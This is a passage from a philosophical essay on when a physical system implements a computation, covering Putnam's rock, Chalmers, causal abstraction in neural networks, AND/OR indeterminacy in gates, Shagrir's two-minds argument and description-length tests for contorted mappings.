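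This is a serious problem for Chalmers's claim to have a general theory of implementation, but less so for his reply to Putnam. If the rock lacks the causal structure of even the simplified translation, it also lacks the richer structure of the original machine. A cognitive scientist who wants to know which algorithm people use needs more detail than the translation provides, but can add that detail.

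Sprevak also asks what kind of relation a mapping is. If a mapping requires abstract mathematical objects to exist, a theory of implementation that relies on mappings has to assume that they do, which is disputed. If a mapping depends on someone's mind, the theory fails to explain computation in non-mental terms. Sprevak accepts that the same question arises wherever scientists use mathematics to describe physical things, but he still considers it a problem.

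Sprevak's main objection is to the requirement that each part occupy its own region. He first shows that the two kinds of automaton can differ only in notation. We can code the counter's state [4, 1, 9] as the single number 2⁴ × 3¹ × 5⁹, or 93,750,000, and recover the three digits by factorizing it. So writing the state as a list doesn't by itself prevent a Putnam-style mapping. The physical separation of the parts has to prevent it, and he argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

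Separate locations for each substate are not necessary, because real computers can keep different items in the same place. A system could store two substates as radio signals at different frequencies that fill the same space. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury and told the pulses apart by their timing. Modern computers also move data around in memory during a calculation and use pointers to record where each item is. Chalmers raised this last example himself and suggested that a looser kind of independence might be enough.

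To show that separate regions are not sufficient, Sprevak picks several adjoining regions inside an object. Each region is an open system, so Putnam's method lets us match its successive conditions to whatever states we like. Sprevak then uses the weak requirement on inputs to treat the borders as the places where each region receives input from the others. Under this mapping, the regions together go through the transitions of a combinatorial-state automaton.

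As described, the construction matches only a single run of the program. Sprevak says it isn't hard to add the counterfactual condition, but he doesn't show how, and Chalmers's argument about growing strings suggests that it is hard. For every combination of substates that might have occurred, each region would need to carry a trace of all the others. A region could do this without growing if its exact physical condition contained unlimited detail, but its neighbours would then have to respond reliably to finer and finer differences at every step, which seems too much to expect of a wall. Sprevak's case against the necessity of separate regions is therefore more convincing than his case against their sufficiency.

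We still need a definition of an independent part. *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* (Mallah, 2014) proposes criteria based on information instead of location. Such criteria might count two radio signals in the same space as separate parts if each could vary without determining the other. Sprevak thinks we should define independence through what the parts represent. The choice of a state mapping would then depend partly on a meaning assignment, so this definition would not help someone who hopes to explain meaning through computation.

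### What the parts are for

Gualtiero Piccinini and other defenders of the mechanistic account try to exclude the rock by asking what its parts are for. On their account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process its states according to a medium-independent rule. Its function is teleological, meaning that it is what the system is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. A rule is medium-independent if it mentions only differences between the states and not what they are made of. Gears and voltages can follow the same rule for addition, but digestion is not medium-independent because it has to act on food. Shagrir discusses the account in these terms, and Curtis-Trudel lists it separately from the causal conditions that Chalmers and others propose.

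This rules out the earlier examples. A wall's function may be to hold up a roof, but its molecules don't have the function of processing text. The function of the strip of paper attached to the zero-outputting device is at most to record inputs, and no part of the device has the function of dividing 91 by 7. So we can reject the prime-testing description even though a mapping exists and supports all the right counterfactuals.

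But the account then has to explain where functions come from. If designers and users supply them, what the server computes depends on what people want from it. That is acceptable for a spreadsheet, but if pain depends on computation, whether the server is in pain would also depend on what people want from it, which is strange. If natural selection supplies them, a creature that came together by chance with a brain exactly like ours would compute nothing. Defenders could instead base functions on what a part now contributes to an organism's survival or goals. This works better for the chance creature, but it doesn't clearly apply to a server, which isn't an organism.

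### Testing a reading by intervention

Chalmers requires that physical causes mirror formal transitions. Research on artificial neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another, has made this requirement more exact. Researchers can record and change any unit in such a network, which they can't do with the neurons of a living brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this work to develop a general account of implementation. They assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and note that Piccinini rejects this assumption.

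Their account describes both the algorithm and the physical system as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that sets its value based on other variables. Their example is a circuit with four binary inputs. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. B₂ does the same for the last two inputs. The output, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, the inputs in each pair differ, so B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and C is 1.

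The circuit is a possible algorithm for a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the same relation holds in both, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not succeeded so far.

To intervene on a variable is to override its mechanism and hold it at a chosen value. If we hold B₁ at 1 in the run above, the circuit now treats the first pair as matching and the second as differing, so C becomes 0. Causal abstraction requires a high-level model to predict the effects of interventions on the low-level system as well as its ordinary behavior. Geiger and colleagues state the requirement as

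τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the low-level system, H is the high-level model, and i is an intervention on L. The function ω translates i into the corresponding intervention on H, and τ translates the values of L's variables into values of H's variables. Run gives the values of all the variables after a model runs. So we should get the same result whether we intervene on L, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run H with it.

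Researchers often test this with an interchange intervention. Suppose they think a group of units in a network carries B₁. They run the network on 1, 0, 1, 0, but set those units to the values they would have had on 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair matches in 1, 1, 1, 0, so the high-level model predicts that the output will change from 1 to 0. A trace of the network's ordinary run can't provide this evidence, because the test creates a combination of inner states that didn't occur in that run.

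In a simple network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units carry B₁. One holds the first input minus the second, and the other holds the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by zero. The two units are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so we can read B₁ directly from the pair. Trained networks are usually less tidy. In earlier experiments on the same task, Geiger and another group of coauthors couldn't find sets of units in a trained network that matched B₁ and B₂. They did find a match after rotating the space of values in a layer, so that each new variable was a mixture of several units. This is like describing a position on a map by its distance north-east and south-east instead of north and east.

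The definition of implementation therefore has two stages. We first redescribe the low-level system in new variables by a one-to-one rule, which loses no information. We then group the new variables, ignore some of the differences between their values, and check that the high-level model predicts the effects of the interventions. But this definition is relative to a class of permitted redescriptions, so whether a system implements a program can depend on which class we choose.

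They show why with a second circuit. D₁ compares the first two inputs, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four, and the output copies D₂. Nothing uses the result of D₁. Yet if we rename D₁ as B₁ and define B₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ agree, the redescribed circuit is exactly the first one. Holding B₁ at 0 requires a rather elaborate change to the second circuit, because we have to fix D₁ at 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the last two inputs and gives 1 when they differ. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would really want to say that this circuit implements the first algorithm.

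Grouping variables can cause a similar problem, even without any redescription. A device could copy its four inputs into four storage cells and then, in one step, output 1 if an even number of the cells contain a 1. Its output would always match the first circuit's. We can treat the first two cells as B₁, with the value 1 when the cells are equal, and treat the last two as B₂ in the same way. Changing the contents of a group then affects the output as the algorithm specifies. The device therefore meets the formal requirement for implementing an algorithm that compares the first two inputs, although no part of the device compares them before the final step.

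We could just as well group the first cell with the third and the second with the fourth, or the first with the fourth and the second with the third. The device implements a different algorithm under each grouping, and each algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on its groups. The storage cells keep all the information about the inputs, and the comparison happens in the mapping rule, just as the division happened in the labels for the prime tester.

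One response is to allow only simple mapping rules. Much research on language models assumes that the relevant variables are represented linearly, so that a rotation or another linear transformation will reveal them. Neuroscientists often make a similar assumption when they use linear regression to match brain activity to a model. The rationale is that later parts of the system could easily use information in this form. But Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Róbert Csordás and colleagues of small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly non-linear way. A strict linear rule would miss a structure that those networks use. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

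They argue that we should choose the class of mappings according to what we want from a computational explanation, and that generalization and prediction are the most useful things to consider. Suppose a researcher fits a very flexible mapping to a network's responses on a thousand inputs. The mapping may match the algorithm on those inputs by memorizing them, and then fail on the next thousand. If a simpler mapping still predicts what the network does, including under interventions, we have a good reason to prefer it.

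Prediction can also be a reason to prefer a description that isn't perfectly accurate. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the comparison algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as equal. A more complicated algorithm with the mistake built in would fit the network exactly. But the simpler algorithm may explain more, especially if the larger system around the network tends to correct the mistake.

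This is a sensible way to choose between hypotheses about a trained network. A researcher can't use it to choose between the three groupings of the copying device, because all three are correct for every input, old or new. The researcher could use any of them to predict the output, but would have to do the comparisons in the mapping rule each time.

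## Can one working machine compute several functions at once?

The device that copied its inputs into storage cells fits several algorithms, but they all compute the same function, since they give the same output for every input. For many circuits, including ordinary logic gates, the physical process doesn't determine which function they compute. Nobody disputes the causal structure of these gates, and the state mappings that give different functions are as simple as the engineer's voltage bands.

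### Swapping the labels

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021), describe a gate with two inputs and one output. Voltages from 0.2 to 0.7 are low, voltages from 1.0 to 1.5 are high, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means true and low means false, an engineer would call this an AND gate, because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If high means false and low means true, she would call it an OR gate, because the output is true when at least one input is true.

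| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Logicians call AND and OR duals because swapping every 1 and 0 in the truth table of one gives the truth table of the other. Some functions are their own duals, including NOT and the three-input majority function, which outputs the value that at least two of its inputs share. A gate for one of these functions computes the same function whichever of its two voltages we label 1.

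Functions that are their own duals are rare. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions from n binary inputs to one binary output, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them are their own duals. With two inputs that is four out of sixteen, and each of the four ignores one of its inputs. With five inputs it is one in 65,536. Fresco and colleagues use this result to argue against the suggestion that only small circuits have the problem. But the count covers all possible functions, and the functions that engineers and brains need are not a random sample of these. Fresco and colleagues claim only to have shifted the burden of proof.

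It is unclear how much the choice between AND and OR matters. Suppose each of two sensors sends the device a high voltage when it detects something, and a high output moves an arm. Someone who treats high as 1 will say the arm moves exactly when both sensors detect something. Someone who treats high as 0 will say it stays still exactly when at least one sensor detects nothing, which is the same fact. Relabelling matters more when people want an answer from the device. A slide rule, for example, adds lengths, but people can multiply with it because its scales are logarithmic.

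### Moving the threshold

The choice is harder to dismiss in a device that Shagrir describes in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. The device responds differently to three bands of voltage, which we can call low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). The table gives its output for each pair of inputs.

| | Input 2 low | Input 2 middle | Input 2 high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
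| Input 1 low | low | middle | middle |
| Input 1 middle | middle | middle | middle |
| Input 1 high | middle | middle | high |

If we set the threshold at 5 volts, low and middle both count as 0 and only high counts as 1. The output is then 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If we set the threshold at 2.5 volts, middle and high both count as 1. The output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device is an OR gate. The higher voltages count as 1 in both cases, so we haven't swapped the labels 0 and 1.

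Suppose the inputs are 3 volts and 7 volts, which give an output in the middle band. With the threshold at 5 volts, the device has turned 0 and 1 into 0. With the threshold at 2.5 volts, the device has turned 1 and 1 into 1 in the same event.

We can't group the bands however we like. Suppose we treated low and high as one state and middle as the other. Two low inputs would give a low output, but a low input and a high input would give a middle output. The same formal inputs would lead to different formal outputs, so this grouping doesn't give us a gate.

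In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (2022), Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir separate the two choices. Regrouping changes the state mapping, while relabelling keeps the groups and changes what they stand for, such as true or false. AND and OR are duals, meaning that swapping the labels turns one into the other, so Shagrir's device might seem to be only a roundabout way of relabelling. Papayannopoulos and colleagues therefore use a slightly different device, whose output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. If only the high band counts as 1, this device computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. If the middle band also counts as 1, it computes OR. Swapping the labels on an XOR gate gives a function that is true when the inputs agree, which isn't OR, so the two readings of this device must differ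 in how they group the voltages.

Counterfactual conditions don't remove either choice. The tables cover every combination of inputs, so each reading correctly describes what the device would have done on other runs. The inputs and the output are on separate wires, and each reading also correctly predicts what happens if we raise the voltage on one of them. The gates therefore pass the tests that the rock failed. Chalmers accepts that some systems implement more than one computation and doesn't think a theory of implementation needs to rule this out.

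We have to use the same threshold throughout a larger circuit. We can read four of Shagrir's gates connected in a row as four ANDs or four ORs, but not as AND, OR, AND, OR, because one gate's output is the next gate's input, and a voltage has to count as the same digit for both. Shagrir gets the alternating pattern by adding a different three-band gate. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when at least one input is low, and middle otherwise, which makes it an AND gate at either threshold. We can read a row that alternates the two kinds of gate as four ANDs if the threshold is 5 volts, or as AND, OR, AND, OR if it is 2.5 volts.

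### What could decide which function it computes?

Suppose the sensors each send either 0 or 7 volts to Shagrir's device, and its output drives an arm. The output is high if both sensors detect something, middle if only one does, and low if neither does. An arm that needs more than 2.5 volts will move if either sensor detects something, so it seems natural to call the device an OR gate. If we leave the device unchanged but replace the arm with one that needs more than 5 volts, the arm will move only if both sensors detect something, and it seems better to call the device an AND gate.

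Shagrir and Sprevak both hold that the function a machine computes in such cases depends on what its states represent. As Papayannopoulos and colleagues explain, Shagrir treats implementation and computation as different relations. He thinks a three-band device implements every structure that its groupings allow, but typically computes only one of the functions. A middle output might represent a command to move in one machine and a command to stay still in another.

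This answer requires an account of what makes a state represent something, and that account can't rely on computation. Egan has a further reason to resist the answer, because she regards content as a gloss, an explanatory comment that theorists add to a computational theory. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she notes his conclusion that if content helps to settle what a system computes, the computational description is partly a gloss too.

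In the two-arm example, we can settle the matter by looking at the wiring, without asking what any voltage represents. *Computation without Representation* (Piccinini 2008) defends a similar view, that functional properties determine what a system computes and that a mechanistic explanation can specify these properties without mentioning content. The relevant surroundings needn't extend far. They might include the keyboard and display for a desktop computer, and the sensory receptors and muscle fibres for a brain.

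Shagrir objects that we can regroup the surroundings as well. An arm might stay still when the output is low, move slowly when it is in the middle and move fast when it is high. We would then have to decide whether slow movement counts as moving, which is the same choice we faced with the voltages. We could avoid it by requiring a particular physical kind of movement, but that would again tie minds to particular materials. Shagrir admits that the surroundings help in some cases, and a biologist who studies one animal may not need more than that. The surroundings seem less helpful with relabelling, because knowing that a high voltage moves the arm doesn't tell us whether to call moving 1 or 0. Piccinini, however, thinks that they settle that choice too.

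Hemmo and Shenker, in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, go further than Shagrir. They argue that a system's interaction with its environment cannot by itself single out one of the computations the system implements, and that this multiplicity follows from statistical mechanics. Statistical mechanics groups a system's exact states into broader ones, as when we give a gas's temperature without saying where each molecule is. A computation also groups exact states, and one sequence of exact states fits many groupings. We can group the environment's exact states in more than one way too, as with the slow and fast movements of the arm.

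Hemmo and Shenker say that it is dualistic to let the environment determine which computation a machine performs. This seems too strong if the environment responds to some groupings and not others. Whether a key opens a door depends on the lock, but that doesn't make the key partly non-physical. Their own solution, which Papayannopoulos and colleagues quote from earlier work, is an identity theory, which holds that mental states are physical states. Someone who accepts it can say what a person is thinking without choosing a computation, but can no longer say that running the right program is enough for a mind.

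Joe Dewhurst avoids the choice between AND and OR by describing what the device computes without using 0 and 1. On his account, the three-band device performs a single computation that takes certain voltages to other voltages, and whether to call it AND or OR is a separate matter of interpretation. Fresco and colleagues reply that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, and that two electrical AND gates would too if one worked between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100. They also object that an AND gate and an OR gate could compute the same function. Dewhurst can accept this last result, since he denies that the difference between AND and OR is computational.

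Dimitri Coelho Mollo's more abstract version avoids the hydraulic example. He describes the device by the pattern in its three-by-three table, without mentioning volts, so a hydraulic device with three bands of water pressure could have the same pattern. Like Piccinini, he appeals to what the mechanism is for, but he takes its most basic functional structure to be the same in every setting.

It isn't always obvious which structure is the basic one. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe another device whose output voltage is the product of its two input voltages, so that 0.4 and 0.5 volts give 0.2. The device is an AND gate if we sort the voltages into two suitable bands, has a more detailed table if we use three bands, and multiplies if we use the exact voltages. If the most detailed description always counts as basic, every digital gate probably computes some continuous function of its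 voltages that its designers never cared about. If the basic description is instead the one that matters to the rest of the machine, we again have to look at the device's surroundings to identify it.

Fresco and colleagues don't regard the multiplicity as a problem to solve. They say that nothing favours either description of the AND/OR gate, so it is indeterminate which function it computes. But they say that a box that could be adding numbers, or multiplying them by adding their logarithms, does both. This is a different claim, because if a device computes both functions, the question of what it computes has a definite answer. It seems simpler to say that the gate also computes both functions, because both tables are true of it.

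Either way, a researcher who favours one function has to give a reason. Fresco and colleagues discuss a neuron in the locust's visual system that helps the animal escape approaching objects. Part of this cell combines its inputs in a way that fits addition, but also fits multiplication if the signals are logarithms. The researcher can't tell which from the cell's inputs and outputs, and has to look elsewhere, such as at neighbouring cells. Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains benefit from this ambiguity, because one structure could provide different computations for several tasks.

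The claim that one device computes several functions is much less damaging to science than the claim that a rock implements every program. Curtis-Trudel points out that computational explanations depend on contrasts. For example, we might explain why a laptop sorts long lists slowly by saying that it uses a slow sorting algorithm instead of a faster one. That explanation fails if the laptop implements every sorting algorithm. Shagrir's device still allows contrasts, because it computes AND and OR but doesn't compute XOR under any choice of two-way grouping and labels.

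Researchers may also have good grounds for preferring one of the remaining descriptions. Egan (2012) says we should consider how a computation is used when someone exercises a cognitive capacity. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, argue that scientists can single out a computational description by the same methods they use to choose between physical hypotheses. Choosing a description this way is reasonable for explaining how a locust escapes, but like Schweizer's appeal to useful mappings, it doesn't help settle whether the locust feels anything.

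### Two minds in one circuit

Shagrir uses this multiplicity to argue against Chalmers's thesis that the right computational structure is enough for a mind. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, he assumes for the sake of argument that some combinatorial-state automaton is enough for a mind. We then build that automaton from gates with several voltage bands, choosing each gate so that grouping the bands differently makes the same circuit run another automaton with as many gates and as much memory. If the other automaton is also enough for a mind, the circuit has two minds.

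The two automata could even be copies of one another. The gate that computes AND at either threshold turns two inputs of 3 volts into an output of about 3 volts. This counts as turning 0 and 0 into 0 if the threshold is 5 volts, and 1 and 1 into 1 if it is 2.5 volts. A circuit of such gates could therefore be in two different states of the same program at once. Shagrir imagines that one of the resulting minds sees a wholly red ball while the other sees a wholly blue one, and neither has to know about the other.

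Shagrir's argument requires grouping the physical states differently, because relabelling the same groups wouldn't produce a second mind. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout a circuit, its ANDs become ORs, but the same groups of physical states still cause one another, so a functionalist has no reason to count the circuit twice.

Three bands are too few for the general construction, however. Suppose both automata need an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and its input is in the middle band. With the threshold at 5 volts, the input counts as 0, so the output must be above 5 volts. With the threshold at 2.5 volts, the input counts as 1, so the output must be below 2.5 volts, and no voltage meets both conditions. One of Shagrir's examples, a gate meant to compute XOR at the higher threshold and NAND (the opposite of AND) at the lower one, has a similar fault. If both inputs are 3 volts,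 both count as 1 at the lower threshold, so the gate should output 0. It outputs a middle voltage instead, which counts as 1.

Shagrir also allows for gates with more stable bands, and four bands can carry every combination of two digits, one for each automaton. But two thresholds can't separate all four combinations, because any voltage above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. At least one automaton must therefore treat bands that aren't next to each other as the same digit. This still satisfies Chalmers's conditions, but it weakens Shagrir's reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith, who requires the states in each group to be physically similar. Shagrir accepts this requirement because he thinks his construction meets it.

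An engineer could avoid the odd groupings by sending two signals of different frequencies down each wire and making the gates process them separately. The result would be much like two circuits that share their wires. Chalmers accepts such cases, and suggests that a powerful enough computer might have two minds if it ran two complex AI programs at once.

Shagrir thinks Chalmers should be more worried. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), he argues that the possibility causes three kinds of trouble for the thesis, the most vivid of which is about knowledge. Suppose a person's muscles respond to one grouping of her brain states, and a second grouping gives her brain another mind. The second mind might decide to raise an arm and believe it had done so, while the arm stayed still. If such minds are possible, it's hard to say how any of us could know that we aren't one of them. This is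 uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false, since other views of the mind also struggle to rule out that we are badly deceived.

Another difficulty concerns supervenience, the principle that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. The same voltages accompany both the experience of a red ball and the experience of a blue one, so Shagrir doubts that the mental still depends on the physical in the right way. Chalmers could answer that an exact copy of the circuit would also have both minds, so the physical facts still determine which minds exist. But he would have to mention a way of grouping the voltages, as well as the voltages themselves, to explain why one of those minds sees red.

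Shagrir also questions whether the thesis can provide the foundations Chalmers wants for cognitive science. Psychologists try to explain what a person says and does. If her brain implements two automata that are each enough for a mind, psychologists need to know which one controls her speech and movements, and they can't work that out just from knowing that both are running.

To allow only one mind per brain, someone could use a concept from Scheutz and say that only the automaton that captures a system's full causal structure has a mind. Shagrir considers this ad hoc. It would mean that a woman would no longer have a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. One could instead require the automaton to control a body in the right way. That would exclude the mind whose arm never moves, but the automaton alone would no longer be enough for a mind.

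Shagrir doesn't prove that a physical system could have two minds in this way, partly because nobody knows which automata would be enough for a mind. Even if he is right, Chalmers can accept the additional minds and keep his thesis that the right computation is enough for a mind, because that thesis doesn't limit a brain to one mind.

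## What makes a reading contorted, and why do so few plain ones survive?

We can state either reading of Shagrir's three-band gate in one line by giving a threshold of 5 volts or 2.5 volts. Putnam's mapping for the rock takes longer to state because it lists which collections of conditions count as A and which as B, and the list grows with the length of the run. A reading is contorted if its rule has to list cases one by one, so that the rule already contains the structure we claim to find in the physical system. Contortion comes in degrees, and we can measure it by the length of the rule.

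### Counting the bits in a rule

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. As Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains, a string of a million 1s has a short description because a program can print it using little more than the number 1,000,000. A record of a million coin tosses almost always takes about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

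Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, ranks rival readings of a physical system by description length. He treats a reading as a pair of functions, one from states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine, and the other from inputs to the machine to interventions on the system. Simplicity matters only if the pair gets the counterfactuals right, so he adds description length to the conditions that Chalmers and others had already proposed.

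Suppose we want to read a rock as an eight-bit machine that runs for 1,000 steps. The rock's successive conditions have no pattern that matches the machine's states, so the rule for reading them has to list the state we assign to each one. Each state takes 8 bits to write down, so the whole table may take as many as 8,000 bits. If we are reading a real eight-bit chip, we can count every wire above 2 volts as a 1 and every other wire as a 0. If this rule takes 30 bits to write down, it takes 30 bits whether the run lasts 1,000 steps or a billion. Over three steps, however, the rock's table takes only 24 bits, which is less than the chip's rule.

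The figure of 8,000 bits is an upper limit, because the machine's run may have a pattern. If the machine follows a short program, we can put that program into the rule and advance it one step whenever the rock changes. The rule might then need only a few hundred bits, however long the run. But it would use the rock only as a counter, and any other changing object would work as well. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, compares such readings to carving. We can find a table in any large enough chunk of matter by mentally removing the rest, but we supply the table's shape.

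We therefore need to know how much the rock contributes. A reader who commented on Manheim's *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* (2024) suggested a way to measure this with two strings of bits, one describing a meditating person's nervous system for a second and the other describing swirling sand. The measure is the length of the shortest program that produces the nervous-system string when given the sand string, divided by the length of the shortest program that produces the same string with no input. The ratio would be near 0 if the sand already contained nearly everything, and near 1 if the rule supplied nearly all of it. The reader expected a result close to 1.

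That expectation is right if the sand is random. Random noise has roughly a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of shortening the description of a given run by 100 bits.

Plain readings are few because short rules are few. There are two strings of one bit, four strings of two bits, and so on, so fewer than 2ᴸ rules are shorter than L bits. An eight-bit machine has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 states. Given a complete record of the rock, the rules shorter than 100 bits can produce fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of those sequences, or less than one in 2⁷⁹⁰⁰. Someone who wants a particular sequence will almost certainly need a longer rule, unless the sequence is simple enough to produce without the rock.

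A short rule can't give a very simple system a rich reading, even by luck. If a short program produces the system's whole history and a short rule turns that history into a run, then the two together are a short program for the run. So the rule must be at least about as long as the difference between the run's description length and the history's. Suppose 200 bits are enough to record when a thermostat switched on and off during a day. A reading on which the thermostat went through a run with a description length of a million bits needs a rule of at least about 999,800 bits, so the rule contains nearly all of the run's structure.

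Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, reaches the same conclusion about a proton pump, a molecule that moves protons across a membrane. While carrying flies out of his house in a plastic bag, he wondered whimsically whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump. He decided that it wasn't, because seeing the flies, making an effort and understanding the task all require machinery that the pump lacks. In the same essay, he attributes some degree of consciousness to every physical system, but he doesn't attribute the contents of his own mind to the pump.

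Contorted readings are also useless for prediction. If we know that a dog's thirst signals are active, we can expect it to go to its water bowl. According to the essay on Reducing Suffering, we can also find "thirst signals" in the molecules of a wall under some mapping, but this doesn't help us predict where the molecules will go next, and we have to add new entries to the mapping once they move. Curtis-Trudel describes a related problem with explanation. If a robot implements every pathfinding algorithm, we can always name one that would have produced the path it took, so our explanations of its past can never fail.

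### A four-bit adder

Counting rules shows that plain readings are scarce, but a small device makes it easier to see what eliminates the others. One example is a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers and drops any carry out of the leftmost place, so it adds modulo 16 and 15 + 1 gives 0. In one row of its table, the inputs 0001 and 0001 give the output 0010. The essay on Reducing Suffering lists three ways to read this row, and the table below extends them to two more rows.

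| Marks | Read from left to right | Read from right to left | With 0 and 1 swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0001, 0001 → 0010 | 1, 1 → 2 | 8, 8 → 4 | 14, 14 → 13 |
| 0001, 0010 → 0011 | 1, 2 → 3 | 8, 4 → 12 | 14, 13 → 12 |
| 0011, 0001 → 0100 | 3, 1 → 4 | 12, 8 → 2 | 12, 14 → 11 |

The first row alone would give us little reason to prefer one column to another, but the other rows give us more. When we read from right to left, the device seems to add 8 and 4 to get 12, but then 8 and 8 give 4. A number paired with itself always gives half that number, rounded down. The operation is addition with the carries moving in the wrong direction, and it is hard to think of a use for it.

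The swapped reading is more reasonable. With the digits swapped, a mark that we would ordinarily read as x is read as 15 − x. If the swapped readings of the inputs are a and b, their ordinary readings are 15 − a and 15 − b, which add up to 30 − a − b. The swapped reading of that sum is 15 − (30 − a − b), or a + b − 15, which is the same as a + b + 1 modulo 16. So on this reading the device adds its inputs and then adds one more, which an engineer could well build a circuit to do.

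These three readings are among the 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways to assign the numbers from 0 to 15 to the sixteen marks. Under each, the device computes some operation on those numbers, but only eight make it an adder modulo 16. In an adder, 0000 has to stand for 0, because the device gives 0000 when both inputs are 0000, and 0 is the only number that stays the same when added to itself. Once we choose a number for 0001, the table fixes the rest, since 0010 must be twice that number, 0011 three times it, and so on. The number has to be odd, because repeatedly adding an even number never reaches the odd ones. This leaves 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15.

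If we choose 3, the first row becomes 3 + 3 = 6. If we choose 15, which equals −1 modulo 16, every mark stands for the negative of its usual number.

Suppose the device also has a setting in which it multiplies modulo 16. It then gives 0001 for 0001 times 0001. If 0001 stood for 3, this would mean that 3 times 3 is 3, when it should be 9. The only odd number that equals its own square modulo 16 is 1, so just one of the 21 trillion labellings remains.

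Each of the remaining labellings correctly describes an operation that the device performs on the numbers we have assigned. But for nearly all of them, the shortest description of that operation still includes addition: convert the assigned numbers to the usual ones, add those, and convert the sum back.

We can't tell from the adder whether 1011 means 11 or −5, because the two are equal modulo 16. We have to look at what else the machine does with the number. The essay on Reducing Suffering describes a learning agent that receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111 for an action and keeps taking it. The agent then receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and avoids the action from then on. In two's complement, the rewards are 3, 6 and 7, followed by −1, −5 and −8, which explains why the agent changed its behavior. If we read them all as positive, the agent stopped taking the action just as its rewards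 rose to 15, 11 and 8, and we would need a more complicated explanation.

### Why one solution is usually the only one

Some readings remain tied however much of the system we examine. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter invented a formal system that uses only the symbols p, q and the hyphen. Its rules produce strings such as "--p---q-----", in which the number of hyphens after the q always equals the number before it. If we read p as "plus" and q as "equals", this string means that 2 plus 3 equals 5. But we can also read p as "equals" and q as "taken from", so that the string means that 2 equals 3 taken from 5. Every string the rules produce is true under both readings, and the readings are equally short.

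Hofstadter also tried reading p as "horse", q as "happy" and the hyphen as "apple". This reading takes no longer to state than the other two, but under it the strings that the rules produce make no more sense than the strings they don't produce. A good reading therefore needs both a short rule for interpreting the symbols and a useful result. Most candidates lack one or the other, and two sensible readings of the same system tend to be closely related, like subtraction and addition or AND and OR.

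Daniel Dennett calls the scarcity of sensible readings the cryptographer's constraint. If we find one solution to a large enough puzzle, we have almost certainly found the only one. He composed a small crossword with two complete solutions to show that exceptions are possible, but the effort of constructing one increases quickly with the size of the grid.

Claude Shannon had worked out a numerical version in 1949. Suppose someone enciphers an English message by replacing each letter with another throughout. There are 26! possible keys, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. English is repetitive, so a letter in ordinary prose carries only about 1.5 bits, compared with 4.7 for a random letter. The difference gives us about 3.2 bits per letter to reject wrong keys, so we need about 28 letters to match the 88 bits of the key. Shannon called this length the unicity distance. A much shorter message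 usually has several sensible solutions, and a longer one usually has just one.

The same calculation applies to the rock. Each step in a prescribed run of the eight-bit machine gives us 8 bits for rejecting a wrong mapping, since only one of 256 states is correct. A 30-bit rule can therefore match the run by luck for about four steps, so a match that lasts a thousand steps isn't luck. If we choose the program after seeing the data, we have to add its length to the length of the rule, but a long enough run will still provide more bits than the total.

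A one-time pad combines each bit of the message with a fresh random bit from a key as long as the message, and nobody can break it. For any enciphered text and any message of the same length, there is a key that turns one into the other. The 8,000-bit table for the rock is a key of this kind.

Manheim describes almost exactly this construction in his reply to the question about the sand. We combine the bits of the mind's state with the bits of the sandstorm's state, once for the start and once for the end. The two results are keys that turn the sand's states into the mind's. Only the mind did any thinking, and we used its answers to make the keys.

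### When the mapping plays the chess

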